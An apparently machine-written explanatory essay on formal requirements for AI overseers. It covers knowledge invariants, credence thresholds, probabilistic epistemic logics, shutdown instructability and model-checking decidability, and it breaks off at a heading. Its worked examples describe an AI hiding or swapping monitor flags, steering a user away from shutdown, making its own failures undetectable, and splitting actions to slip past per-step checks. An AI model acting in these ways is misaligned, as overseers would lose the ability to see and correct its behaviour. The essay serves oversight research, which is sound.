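# Replacing certain knowledge with credence thresholds and calibration in requirements on AI overseers

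## What does it mean to require that an overseer know when to step in?

Human oversight is the supervision of an AI system by someone with the authority to stop or correct it. The overseer may be a person, a group or a second AI model that monitors the first. A safety specification lists conditions that a system must satisfy in every situation it can reach, and it can include conditions on the overseer as well as on the AI. One such condition is that whenever the overseer ought to stop the AI, the overseer knows it. Overseers almost never have such certainty, so weaker conditions use probability instead, requiring that the overseer be confident enough or that the overseer's confidence match the facts. But an AI can influence what its overseer believes, and it can do so within any error that a weaker condition tolerates.

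### A stop button is not enough

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs causal power (a working way to intervene), epistemic access (knowing what to do and when), self-control, and fitting intentions (roughly, wanting to do the job). An operator with a working stop button has causal power, but the button doesn't help if the operator wrongly believes that all is well. Sterz and colleagues allow an overseer to be unsure about parts of the situation as long as they know enough to reduce the risk, which leaves open how much is enough.

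Some of an overseer's ignorance has mundane causes. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on interrupting AI agents, points to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, and to the way attention decays when a process rarely calls for action. The AI can also cause this ignorance, since it may write the reports and choose which results to show. When Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term corrigibility in 2015 for an AI's acceptance of human correction, they listed "do not manipulate or deceive the programmers" separately from "tolerate being turned off". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the list but addresses only problems close to tolerating shutdown, leaving manipulation and deception aside. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but an AI's obedience to every stop order gives overseers little control if the AI also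 controls whether anyone issues one.

The same gap appears in logic. Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two robots that push a carriage around a ring with positions 0, 1 and 2. Robot 1 can always keep the carriage away from position 1 by waiting when the carriage is at 0 and pushing when it is at 2. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a widely used logic of what agents can bring about, robot 1 therefore counts as able to avoid position 1. But earlier in the same example, robot 1 senses only the color of the floor, and positions 0 and 2 look the same to it, so it cannot tell when to wait and when to push. Plain ATL assumes that every agent always knows the current state, so a proof in ATL that an overseer "can prevent harm" may rest on a strategy that the overseer lacks the information to follow.

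### The knowledge invariant

Writing down the missing condition requires a model of the AI, the overseer and their surroundings. A *state* is a complete snapshot of all three, and a *run* is a sequence of states that represents one possible history. The overseer's *local state* is all the information the overseer has at a given moment, such as the report on the screen and their memory of earlier reports. *Warrant*, written w, is the proposition that the overseer ought to intervene, which is either true or false in each state.

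The operator K stands for the overseer's knowledge. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, give the standard definition for CTLK, a logic that combines branching time with knowledge: K w holds in a state if w is true in every reachable state that leaves the overseer with the same local state. There is no psychology in this. An overseer "knows" whatever their evidence settles, whether or not they have drawn the conclusion. With AG for "at every point of every possible run", the requirement is

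AG (w → K w)

or, in words: always, if intervention is warranted, then the overseer knows that it is.

A single safe run can break this invariant. Suppose w is true in some state s, and a safe run passes through a state s′ in which the overseer has the same local state. The overseer can't distinguish s from s′, and w is false in s′, so K w is false in s. Since w is true in s, the implication fails there, and so does the invariant. This is true however unlikely the safe run is, even if it occurs only once in a billion runs.

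The invariant also rules out all uncertainty about whether intervention is warranted, although its wording seems to rule out only missed interventions. If it holds, then by the argument just given, no warranted state can share a local state with an unwarranted one. The overseer therefore also knows when intervention is *not* warranted.

Engineers who design fault detectors have long faced this problem. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives a minimal case in which a system emits the signal p forever and may suffer one hidden error. The observer sees the same endless row of p's whether or not the error occurs, so it can never know that there was one. If a visible signal r follows every error, and only errors, the observer does find out, but only after the error has happened. Bollig therefore requires only that the observer *eventually* know that an error has occurred. In another of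 his examples, the signal is sure to come but may take arbitrarily many steps, so no fixed deadline can be guaranteed. If an overseer is supposed to prevent harm, knowledge that arrives after the harm may be useful only for investigating what went wrong.

What an overseer knows also depends on its memory. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (2026) includes a case in which an observer with perfect recall still knows something that a memoryless observer stops knowing as soon as the signal that revealed it has passed. Whoever writes the specification therefore decides how much the overseer counts as knowing by choosing what goes into its local state. Assuming that a tired human reviewer has perfect recall would make the requirement look easier to satisfy than it is.

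The requirement can be relaxed without using probabilities. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) notes that a specification nobody can realize is pointless, and *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (2017) describes a completeness condition with an exemption: if no alarm is raised, either the fault did not occur or the available observations made it impossible to detect. This is fair for a broken valve, which can't control the sensor readings, but an AI may have considerable control over them. It could satisfy the condition by making its own failures undetectable, so the exemption covers exactly the cases that oversight is meant to catch.

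### Credence instead of certainty

The alternative is to ask for less than certainty. The overseer's *credence* in a claim is the probability they assign to it given their local state (the formal definition needs probabilities on the runs). Two requirements use it:

- The *alert requirement*: whenever intervention is warranted, the overseer's credence in warrant is at least some threshold θ.
- The *permission requirement*: the AI proceeds only when the overseer's credence that it is safe to proceed is at least 1−ε. The number ε is the *tolerance*, the probability of error that the requirement accepts.

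A third option is to require *calibration*, which means that a claim is true in a fraction c of the cases where the overseer has credence c in it.

A small example shows how these behave. An AI carries out a long series of tasks, and intervention is warranted in 10% of them. Before each task a monitor gives the overseer either a flag or a clean report, and the overseer has nothing else to go on. An honest monitor flags 90% of the warranted tasks and 5% of the unwarranted ones. Out of 1,000 tasks, on average:

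| Report | Warranted | Not warranted | Total | Credence in warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 90 | 45 | 135 | 90/135 = 2/3 |
| Clean | 10 | 855 | 865 | 10/865 ≈ 1.2% |

The overseer never knows that intervention is warranted, because 45 safe tasks look exactly the same after a flag and 855 do after a clean report. The knowledge invariant therefore fails in all 100 warranted tasks, even though this monitor catches nine out of ten of them. The overseer never knows that a task is safe either, because 10 of the clean reports are wrong.

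The permission requirement works much better. Suppose the tolerance is ε = 0.05, so the AI needs a credence of at least 95% that it is safe to proceed. After a clean report, its credence is about 98.8%, so it goes ahead. After a flag, its credence is only 1/3, so it has to wait. Of the 865 tasks that go ahead, ten warranted intervention, or about 1.2%, which is well within the tolerance.

The alert requirement still has a problem even though it no longer demands certainty. In the ten warranted tasks with clean reports, the overseer's credence in warrant is about 1.2%, so the requirement fails for any θ above that figure. If θ is at or below it, every task passes, flagged or not, and the requirement gives the overseer no information. The problem is the word "whenever", which means the condition has to hold in every warranted case. Lowering the threshold from certainty to 2/3, or even to 5%,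 therefore does not help. If the requirement instead asked for a credence of at least θ in 90% of warranted tasks, the honest monitor would pass for any θ up to 2/3.

All of these numbers depend on the AI being unable to affect which tasks the monitor flags. If it can, the 90% and 5% rates change, and an overseer who still assigns 1.2% after a clean report may be badly wrong.

### Carey and Everitt on vigilance

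*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally models an overseer who has to intervene when intervention is needed. The AI first makes a decision that may influence whether the human asks it to shut down, then a second decision that may influence whether it does shut down. For example, a future chatbot trained to maximize the time a user spends talking to it could steer the conversation so that the user never wants to leave, or it could respond to a shutdown request by opening a new window.

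They call the AI's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: if the human requests shutdown, the AI shuts down with probability one.
- *Vigilance*: with probability one, the human requests shutdown whenever continuing has a lower expected utility for the human than shutting down, given the information the human has.
- *Caution*: shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero, so that the AI cannot protect itself by becoming indispensable.

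Carey and Everitt prove that any such policy has non-negative expected utility for the human. Unusually, vigilance describes the human's behavior but is a condition on the AI's policy, so the AI must not bring about a situation in which its overseer fails to object.

Vigilance is close to a permission requirement. Suppose a safe task is worth 1 to the human, a wrongly permitted task is worth −L, and stopping is worth 0. If the human's credence that shutdown is warranted is p, the expected value of continuing is (1−p) − pL, which is negative exactly when p exceeds 1/(1+L). A vigilant human must request shutdown above that level. The tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to L = 19, so it suits a setting in which one bad task cancels the value of nineteen safe ones. Once L exceeds 85.5, the human must request shutdown even after a clean report from the honest monitor.

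So the "probability one" in the definition means it must be certain that the overseer responds properly to the evidence. It does not require certainty about warrant. A vigilant overseer can let a bad task through if the evidence favored going ahead.

The overseer matters even if the AI can work out for itself when to stop, because good outcomes under one set of values do not show that the human is in control. Carey and Everitt consider a policy that manipulates the user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. This policy shuts down whenever it should, but if the user's values change so that they simply want the AI to obey, it leaves them worse off than if the AI had shut down.

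The same idea explains why Carey and Everitt insist on probability one. Suppose there is a small chance that the human fails to request shutdown when it is needed. We can then change the human's values, but not their behavior, so that each lapse counts as enormously harmful. However rare the lapses are, the policy is worse on average than shutting down if each lapse is harmful enough. Carey and Everitt conclude that any weaker condition would lose the guarantee of control. The argument is sound, but it relies on harm having no upper limit. If the harm from one lapse has a known limit, a low enough rate of lapses may be acceptable. They concede that their condition is strict, and leave it to future work to find "something close enough to ensure safety in practice".

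A more serious problem here is that vigilance depends on the information the human has. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by deceiving the human or withholding information. The running example suggests that this is too strong. Suppose L is 5, so that a vigilant overseer only has to step in when the credence in warrant exceeds 1/6, and the AI suppresses the monitor's reports. The credence then stays at 10% for every task, so the overseer has no reason to object, and all 100 warranted tasks go ahead instead of 10. The policy is obedient and cautious, the overseer is vigilant, and the human still comes out ahead on average, but by 400 units per 1,000 tasks instead of the 805 they would have gained with the reports. Carey and Everitt do allow that a shutdown instructable agent may manipulate the human in other ways if it does enough good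 to compensate, and withholding information seems to be one of those ways.

Most later work has not tried to relax the vigilance requirement. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker definition of not resisting shutdown, under which an agent may inappropriately influence the decision to shut it down as long as it does shut down later. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) discusses Carey and Everitt's definitions but studies what happens when the human and the AI share a goal and each sees only part of the situation.

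In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows which of two operating systems is running, and only the AI knows which one a piece of code was written for. If the AI always waits for approval, the pair's expected payoff is at most 1. If it runs the older type of code without asking and seeks approval only for the newer type, their expected payoff is 7/4. So the best policy bypasses a perfectly rational overseer half of the time, even though the two have no conflict of interest. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less under optimal play. The AI therefore won't necessarily consult a better-informed overseer more often, and a requirement on the overseer's credence has to come with a rule, like the one in the permission requirement, that makes the AI wait for the overseer's judgment.

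## How do probabilistic epistemic logics express an overseer's credence?

Before a specification can demand a credence of 95%, its author has to say how to compute the overseer's credence from a model of the system. The standard answer is conditional probability. Each run of the system has some probability, and the overseer's local state rules out every run that does not pass through it. The overseer's credence in a claim φ is then

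(probability of the runs that pass through this local state with φ true) / (probability of all runs that pass through this local state)

*Model Checking Probabilistic Knowledge* (Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2016) builds this definition into PLTLK, a logic of time, knowledge and probability. In the running example, where each run has one task, runs with a flag have a total probability of 0.135, and runs with both a flag and a warranted task have a total probability of 0.09. The credence in warrant after a flag is therefore 0.09/0.135, or 2/3, the same as in the count of 1,000 tasks.

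The example depends on each run containing only one task. Suppose a run contains all 1,000 tasks, and the overseer remembers only the latest report. Almost every run then passes through the local state "flag" on some warranted task and, at another time, on some unwarranted one. The fraction above is then close to 1 for both warrant and its opposite, so the two values can't both be credences. This can't happen in PLTLK, because Huang and Kwiatkowska's agents remember everything they have observed. An agent's local state is the whole list of its observations so far, which grows at every step, so no run passes through the same local state twice.

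Credence in this sense is what a perfect reasoner with a correct model of the system would believe. A real overseer may have the wrong error rates for the monitor, or may never calculate the credence. Some logics allow for such differences. Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber's *Epistemic Probability Logic Simplified* gives each agent its own *lottery*, which assigns a positive weight to every possible world. An agent's credence in φ is the total weight of the φ-worlds it can't rule out, divided by the total weight of all the worlds it can't rule out. In one of their models, two agents have the same information about a claim p, but one gives it a credence of 1/2 and the other 1/3. Huang and Kwiatkowska's agents, by contrast, all start from the system's own probabilities. A requirement in their logic constrains the evidence that reaches the overseer, but doesn't ensure that a human overseer responds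 to it correctly.

Fagin and Halpern (1994), in *Reasoning about knowledge and probability*, had already provided a notation for claims about credence. Their language, which Pacuit and Sack, in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, set out in lecture slides, has a knowledge operator for each agent and, separately, inequalities between weighted sums of the agent's probabilities. Weighted sums can express more than a bare threshold. Carey and Everitt's vigilant overseer must request shutdown when continuing has a negative expected value, and with a loss of L for each wrongly permitted task this becomes

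P(¬w) − L · P(w) < 0

where P is the overseer's credence. The stakes then appear in the specification itself, and a reader doesn't have to infer them from the choice of θ or ε.

### No probability without a policy

The definition assumes that every run has a probability, which is a problem when the AI makes its own choices. A model can include a 10% chance that a task warrants intervention, but it usually can't include a probability that the AI will suppress a report, because the specification is supposed to constrain the AI's behavior. Computer scientists call such an open choice *nondeterminism*, and a system that contains one has no single probability distribution over its runs.

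The usual remedy is to fix all the choices before computing probabilities. Huang and Kwiatkowska trace this approach to Halpern and Tuttle's 1993 work on knowledge, probability and adversaries. We first pick a policy, which specifies an action for every finite history. The probability of a history is then the probability of its initial state multiplied by the probability of each later transition, given the action that the policy prescribes. We can use these probabilities to compute credences, then repeat the calculation for other policies.

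The results can differ enormously. Suppose the AI in the running example sits between the monitor and the overseer, and can change each report before passing it on:

| The AI's policy | Credence in warrant after a clean report | Credence in warrant after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on every report unchanged | 1.2% | 66.7% |
| Turn every flag into a clean report | 10% | (no flags occur) |
| Swap flags and clean reports | 66.7% | 1.2% |

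The overseer sees the same words in all three rows, so we can't say what credence a clean report supports until we specify which policy produced it.

The overseer can get a single credence by assigning probabilities to the AI's policies as well. If the policy of passing on every report has probability 90% and the policy of hiding every flag has probability 10%, the credence after a clean report is about 2.2%. But this number depends on how far the overseer trusts the AI, and oversight was meant to avoid taking that trust for granted. The logics therefore quantify over policies instead, requiring that a condition hold under all of them or under at least one.

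The range of policies considered also matters. Huang and Kwiatkowska let a policy depend on the complete state, including facts that no agent can observe. *Model Checking Probabilistic Epistemic Logic for Probabilistic Multiagent Systems*, by Fu, Turrini and colleagues, allows only *uniform* policies, under which each agent acts on its own observations. This restriction is clearly right for a human overseer, who can't press the button in response to something hidden from them. For the AI, it is only as reliable as the model's description of what the AI can observe. If the designer underestimates this, the check will leave out the policies that use the extra information.

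### PCTLK expresses certain knowledge of a chance

PCTLK, which dates from 2011, avoids open choices by modeling a system as a discrete-time Markov chain, in which every transition already has a probability. Its formulas combine atomic propositions with "not" and "and", and with two further operators:

- P≥b [ψ] is true in a state if the runs that start there and satisfy ψ have a total probability of at least b. Here ψ describes the future, for instance X φ ("φ at the next step") or F φ ("φ at some point").
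- K φ means that the agent knows φ, in the same sense as in the knowledge invariant.

The P operator comes from PCTL, a standard logic for probabilistic systems. In the 2013 version of PCTLK, as Termine, Antonucci and colleagues describe it in *Logic and Model Checking by Imprecise Probabilistic Interpreted Systems*, probabilities come from a transition matrix and knowledge comes from a relation between indistinguishable states.

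Suppose an online shop delivers 95% of its orders. In PCTLK, the claim that a customer knows the chance of delivery to be at least 0.9 is written

K P≥0.9 [F delivered]

In this formula, the customer is unsure whether the goods will arrive but certain that the chance of delivery is at least 0.9. Putting a probability inside K leaves K as strict as before, so the formula is true only if the chance is at least 0.9 in *every* state that looks the same to the customer. If the shop might be fraudulent, and a fraudulent shop delivers only 10% of orders, then the formula is false, however rare such shops are.

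PCTLK also has trouble expressing an overseer's uncertainty about the present. The P operator gives the probability of what happens from a given state onward, and in that state w is already true or false, so the chance that the current task warrants intervention is either 1 or 0. For any positive b, saying that the overseer knows this chance is at least b is therefore equivalent to saying that the overseer knows w. After a clean report in the running example, the overseer has a credence of 98.8% that the task is safe, but the chance that it is safe is not 98.8% in any state. The 98.8% is an average over states the overseer cannot tell apart, and neither P nor K computes such an average.

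A 2016 version of PCTLK for concurrent systems has a second epistemic operator, Pr≥b K, called probabilistic knowledge. Its notation is compatible with at least three truth conditions, although its name suggests a credence. The operator could compare b with the *weighted* share of indistinguishable states in which φ is true, which would be a credence. It could compare b with a plain count of those states. After a clean report, the overseer cannot distinguish one kind of warranted state from one kind of unwarranted state, so a count would yield 1/2 where the credence in warrant is 1.2%. The operator could also concern the chance that the agent comes to know φ. Of the three, the alert and permission requirements need the weighted share.

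The models that Termine and colleagues attribute to the 2013 logic consist of states, transition matrices, labels and indistinguishability relations. A transition matrix gives the probability of each next state, but not the probability that the system is currently in one indistinguishable state rather than another. Calculating that also requires an initial distribution and the history since then. So in these models, an operator for probabilistic knowledge expresses a credence only if someone supplies the missing distribution.

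Termine and colleagues object instead that such models assume agents know every transition probability exactly. Their logic replaces each probability with a set of candidates and includes an operator for an agent's belief about the lowest or highest probability of eventually reaching φ. This would suit an overseer who knows only that the monitor misses between 5% and 20% of warranted tasks. But the belief is still about a future event, so it doesn't replace a credence about the current task.

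### PLTLK and the question of who knows the policy

PLTLK has operators for credence itself. Huang and Kwiatkowska define two of them, here with the overseer as the agent:

- A≥h φ: under *every* policy that could have produced the overseer's local state, the credence in φ is at least h.
- E≥h φ: under *some* policy that could have produced it, the credence in φ is at least h.

Policies that never lead to the overseer's local state are excluded, so after a flag, the policy of hiding every flag no longer counts. There are corresponding operators for "at most", "less than" and "greater than".

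With the three policies in the table above, A≥0.95 ¬w is false after a clean report, because hiding flags and swapping reports both leave more than a 5% credence in warrant. E≥0.95 ¬w is true, because credence in ¬w would be at least 0.95 under the honest policy. Whether these formulas are true does not depend on which policy the AI actually follows.

A requirement could instead say that, whatever policy the AI follows, the overseer's credence *given that policy* must meet the threshold. This resembles the A operator but assumes a much better informed overseer. Suppose an AI knows which tasks are warranted and follows one of two policies: it flags exactly the warranted tasks or exactly the unwarranted ones. An overseer who knows the policy can identify every warranted task, because they know what a flag means. An overseer who doesn't know the policy can't be certain from a flag whether a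 task is warranted. The credence in warrant for a flagged task is 1 under one policy and 0 under the other, so A≥θ w fails for every positive θ.

PLTLK can't refer to the actual policy when several are possible, because its formulas are evaluated at a moment in a run, and many policies can produce the same run. Checking a requirement given the policy therefore requires a separate model for each policy, with the AI's choices fixed. Each model then contains only one policy, so A and E agree. Doing this for every policy amounts to assuming that the overseer always knows the AI's current policy.

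In Fu and colleagues' treatment of certain knowledge, by contrast, agents don't know the current policy, and K ranges over every state that looks the same to them, including states that the current policy never reaches. This is closer to the position of someone overseeing a newly trained model. The assumption may understate what an overseer knows after months of testing the model, but the tests support a higher credence only to the extent that the AI behaves the same way outside them.

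Requiring the threshold under every policy can also be impossibly strict. Huang and Kwiatkowska's policies may depend on the full state. If the model lets the AI send either report about any task, then under one policy it sends the current report only when the task is warranted, and under another only when the task is safe. No report can then satisfy A≥0.95 ¬w, so an AI under the permission requirement could never proceed. But if the AI can't alter the monitor or its output, or influence which tasks are warranted, every policy gives the same credence of 98.8% after a clean report, which meets the threshold. The results of such a specification therefore depend mostly on how the model describes what the AI can do to the evidence.

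### PATEL* adds ability but fixes the prior

*A logic of Probabilistic Knowledge and Strategy* (Huang and Luo, 2013) combines credence with what agents can bring about. In its logic, PATEL*, the operator Pr≥d φ is true if the agent's probability of φ is at least d under all possible strategies. The operator ⟨⟨G⟩⟩≥d φ is true if the group G has a strategy that gives φ a probability of at least d, whatever strategies the others follow. The group's strategy must be uniform, so its members can act only on what they observe.

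This repairs the gap in ATL that appeared with the two robots and the carriage. The formula

⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩≥0.95 G ¬harm

requires a strategy that the overseer could actually carry out, with at least a 95% probability that no harm ever occurs. The operator averages over the states that the overseer confuses, so the strategy has to work given the overseer's evidence and not merely in the state that happens to be real.

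Unlike PLTLK, PATEL* gives its agents no memory, so their credences can't come from the probabilities of remembered histories. Huang and Luo instead stipulate, for each observation, a probability distribution over the states that produce it. In the running example, a designer would specify that a clean report means warrant with probability 1.2%. For a fact about the present, this number is the same under every strategy, since strategies affect only what happens next.

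If an AI started to hide flags, the overseer's credence in PATEL* would therefore stay at 1.2%, even though 10% of the tasks with clean reports would now warrant intervention. A credence requirement would still be met after the reports stopped being informative. PATEL* is a reasonable model of an overseer who still trusts last year's error rates, but its Pr operator doesn't reflect the manipulation, because the designer has fixed in advance what each report means.

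Oversight by a group raises a related difficulty. Huang and Luo combine the members' distributions by multiplying them and rescaling the result. In their example, one agent gives a state a probability of 3/4, another gives it 2/3, and the combined probability is 6/7. That makes sense if each agent has independent evidence. But if two overseers have seen no reports and both start from the base rate of 10%, their joint credence in warrant falls to about 1.2%, although neither has learned anything, because the rule counts the shared base rate twice. A specification for a review committee would have to separate what the members learned from what they all assumed at the start.

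### Probability 1 is knowledge again

A credence requirement does not relax the knowledge invariant if it demands a credence of exactly 1. Huang and Kwiatkowska state that, for an atomic proposition p, A=1 p is true exactly when K p is true.

If p is true in every situation that the overseer can't rule out, then its probability is 1 under every policy. If p is false in one such situation, then some policy leads there by a finite history. The probability of that history is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. Under that policy the credence in p is below 1, so A=1 p is false. One safe run in a billion therefore breaks the alert requirement at θ = 1, just as it broke the original invariant.

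The restriction to atomic propositions matters because probability 1 does not always imply knowledge. A fair coin tossed forever will land heads at some point with probability 1, but an endless sequence of tails remains possible, so by the definition of K nobody knows that heads will come up. The same problem arises if a specification defines warrant as a claim about the unlimited future, such as "harm will eventually follow unless someone intervenes". It does not arise here because w is a fact about the current state. Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber define "the agent knows φ" as an abbreviation for "the agent's probability of φ is 1", and they avoid the coin problem by working with countably many worlds that all have positive weight.

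A credence can approach 1 without ever reaching it, which is useful in an example from Huang and Kwiatkowska. A system starts in state s0 and moves to s1 or s2 with equal probability. From s1 it always returns to s0, and once in s2 it stays there. A blind observer wants to know whether the system has reached s2. It can never be certain, because the system could still be moving between s0 and s1. But the probability of this halves every two steps, so an observer who counts steps has a credence of 31/32, or about 97%, after nine steps.

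Huang and Kwiatkowska call this *limit-sure* knowledge, meaning that the formula holds with a threshold of 1−ε for every positive ε. They use it to require of fault detectors that, whenever a failure occurs, the observer's credence in the failure eventually comes arbitrarily close to 1. Like Bollig's requirement for runtime monitors, this sets no deadline. An overseer who has to act within nine steps needs a fixed threshold below 1 and a limit on how long the evidence may take to arrive.

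### Writing the requirements down

With a threshold strictly between 0 and 1, the two requirements from the running example become, in PLTLK,

Alert: G (w → A≥θ w)

Permission: G (go → A≥1−ε ¬w)

where G means "always" and *go* is true whenever the AI proceeds with a task. In PATEL* the operator Pr takes the place of A. To express either requirement for a known policy, one keeps the PLTLK formula and builds the AI's choices into the model.

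When the permission requirement fails, A≥0.95 ¬w is false, so E>0.05 w is true by the rules that relate A to E. This means there is a policy that fits everything the overseer has seen and under which the credence in warrant exceeds 5%. The designer can examine that policy and decide whether the AI could really follow it.

The claim inside the operator must cover everything that has to be safe. Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber point out that if "belief" means a credence above some threshold, an agent can believe p and believe q without believing both together. Suppose an AI wants to change two files, and the overseer has a credence of 97% that each change is safe. If the two are independent, the credence that both are safe is only about 94%, so each change meets a 95% threshold but the pair does not. With twenty changes at 95% each, the probability that all are safe could even be zero, if exactly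 one is certain to be bad. By contrast, an overseer who knows that each change is safe also knows that all of them are. A specification that replaces K with a threshold therefore can't keep checking an action piece by piece, and an AI that may choose how to divide its work into requests could exploit such checks.

Finally, a phrase like "the overseer knows with 90% probability" can mean several things, and these logics write them differently:

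- *Certain of a high chance*: K P≥0.9 [X ¬w]. The overseer knows that the next task has at least a 90% chance of being safe.
- *High credence*: A≥0.9 ¬w. Given the evidence, the overseer is at least 90% confident that the current task is safe.
- *High chance of being certain*: P≥0.9 [F K w]. There is at least a 90% chance that the overseer will come to know that intervention is warranted.

In the running example, the overseer is certain before every task that the chance is high, simply because the base rate is 90%. The overseer would still be certain if the AI suppressed every report, so requiring this certainty places almost no constraint on oversight.

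An overseer who is certain that a future event has a high chance also has high credence in that event, at least once we fix a policy under which the odds depend only on the current state. The overseer's credence is an average of the chances in the states it can't tell apart, so if every chance is at least 0.9, the credence is too. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose 95% of online shops are honest and deliver 95% of orders, while the rest deliver 10%. A customer who can't tell the shops apart has a credence of about 91% in delivery, but can't be certain that the chance is at least 0.9, because it is only 0.1 for one shop in twenty.

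A high chance of being certain can go together with a very low credence. Replace the honest monitor with one that still flags 90% of warranted tasks but never raises a false alarm. A flag now proves that the task is warranted. Let *new* be true when a task has begun and no report has arrived. In PCTLK, this monitor satisfies

AG (new ∧ w → P≥0.9 [F K w])

although at that moment the overseer's credence in warrant is still 10%. The requirement also tolerates the tenth of warranted tasks that the monitor misses, which the alert requirement does not. But the tolerance covers only missed detections. The original honest monitor, with its 5% rate of false alarms, fails completely, because its flags never make the overseer certain of anything.

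Replacing certain knowledge of w (K w) with a credence of at least 2/3 in w lets the honest monitor pass again, since it flags 90% of the warranted tasks and each flag supports a credence of exactly 2/3. The resulting formula needs an operator for the chance of a future event and, nested inside it, an operator for the overseer's credence when that event occurs. PCTLK's K and P can't express that credence, but the syntax of Huang and Luo's PATEL* allows this nesting, provided the designer gets the meaning of a flag right.

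## Can a machine check a requirement on credence?

In *model checking*, a program determines whether a formula is true of every run of a finite model of a system, whereas testing covers only some runs. If the formula fails on any run, the program finds one. Whether this works for credence depends mainly on how much the overseer remembers.

The overseer's memory can also change the result of the check. Suppose the AI in the running example has a 10% probability of being faulty from the start and is otherwise sound throughout. Before each task, the monitor independently flags a faulty AI with probability 90% and a sound one with probability 5%. The first report is a flag and the second is clean. An overseer who remembers only the latest report has a credence of 1.2% that the AI is faulty, so the AI may proceed under a 5% tolerance. An overseer who remembers both reports has a credence of 17.4%,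 so the AI has to wait.

### Overseers who see only the current report

This is the easiest case, because the overseer has only finitely many local states. The K operator of PCTLK, the logic of knowledge and chance, works this way. Fu and colleagues note that the 2013 version of PCTLK translates into PCTL, the same logic without the knowledge operator, which the model checker PRISM can check. Checking a PCTL formula on a Markov chain takes polynomial time. For the 2016 version, whose models are concurrent programs, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows polynomially with the input, but every known method can take exponential time. The case studies for the 2016 version are an online payment protocol and the dining philosophers, a textbook problem about sharing resources.

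These translations cover K and P, which can't express a credence about the present. But if the designer has already fixed what each report means, as PATEL* requires, the checker only has to compute the credence once for each report and label the states where it is high enough. The permission requirement then becomes that the AI never proceeds from an unlabeled state, which an ordinary model checker can verify.

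Checking a requirement on credence is much harder if the credence has to come from the system's own probabilities. Van der Meyden and Patra (2015), in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, consider agents who know the time and their current observation but forget earlier observations. If an overseer of this kind sees only the clock, their credence in warrant is a sequence of numbers, one for each step. A method that could decide, for every system and every threshold, whether this sequence ever exceeds the threshold would also solve the positivity problem for linear recurrences, which, like the closely related Skolem problem, has been open since the 1930s.

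Van der Meyden and Patra cite a 2006 result that may offer a way around this in practice. It makes such questions decidable except for a set of thresholds that can be made as small as one likes. These exceptions lie near values that the probabilities approach in the long run. If 5% is one of them, the designer can try 4.9%.

Comparing credences at different times is a more serious problem. A security specification may say that watching an exchange must not change an adversary's credence in a secret, which is a simple comparison between two times. Van der Meyden and Patra show that if formulas can combine credences from several times into arbitrary polynomials, checking them is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. This holds even for a single Markov chain with four states and an agent who sees only the clock. The chain's probabilities can encode (1/2)ⁿ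 and n(1/2)ⁿ at step n, which is enough to turn any polynomial equation in whole numbers into a question about credences, and no algorithm can determine which of those equations have solutions.

Whether a machine can check a requirement also depends on how much the AI remembers. If policies can use the whole history of observations, checking a formula against all the observation-based policies that Fu and colleagues allow is undecidable, even for one agent. If each choice depends only on the current observation, the problem is decidable but NP-hard, so no one expects a method that is always fast. In their experiments with two robots on a grid, computing the highest probability of a robot reaching its goal took about 90 minutes on a model with just 196 states, while computing the lowest took four seconds. *EPMC Gets Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* presents a later tool that has both an exact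 algorithm and an approximate one.

Assuming a memoryless AI is riskier than assuming a memoryless overseer. Suppose an AI passes on honest reports for 100 tasks and then starts to hide flags. If its observations are the same before and after, no memoryless policy behaves this way, so the check leaves it out. The designer can add a task counter that the AI sees, but has to think of this in advance.

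### Overseers who remember everything

Perfect recall is a natural assumption if the overseer is a monitoring model with a complete log. Checking knowledge remains decidable under this assumption, because the checker only has to track which states are still possible, and a finite system has finitely many sets of states. To check credence, it also has to track how probable each state is, and those probabilities can take infinitely many values.

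Van der Meyden and Patra prove that it is undecidable whether an overseer's credence in a simple fact p can ever exceed a given number. Huang and Kwiatkowska state the problem in a form that fits oversight: "always, the credence in ¬p is at least 1−λ". The proof uses *probabilistic finite automata*, machines that read a word one letter at a time. Each letter determines the probabilities of moving to each possible next state, and a word's acceptance probability is the chance that the machine finishes in one of its designated final states. It is undecidable whether an automaton accepts some word with probability greater than λ. Van der Meyden and Patra turn this into a question about credence as follows:

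1. Build a system that contains the automaton. At each step the system picks a letter at random, with equal probabilities, and the automaton moves as that letter dictates.
2. Show the overseer the letters but not the automaton's state.
3. Let p be true whenever the automaton is in a final state.

The system picks letters without regard to the automaton's state, so the overseer learns from a letter how the automaton moved but not where it was before. After any sequence of letters, the overseer's credence in p thus equals the acceptance probability of that word. The credence in ¬p stays at or above 1−λ forever if and only if no word has an acceptance probability greater than λ. A program that could always check whether the credence stays that high could also decide whether such a word exists, which no program can do.

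Let p be warrant and λ the tolerance, and suppose the AI proceeds at every step. The condition is then the permission requirement, and the letters are reports. If some sequence of reports would raise the credence in warrant above the tolerance, a program can find it by trying longer and longer sequences. But a safety check is meant to confirm that no such sequence exists, and no program can do that in every case.

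The proof uses only one overseer, one simple fact and a Markov chain in which nobody makes choices. The problem is undecidable even for automata with 25 states. So simplifying the formula or fixing the AI's policy won't make it decidable.

### Failures that are permanent

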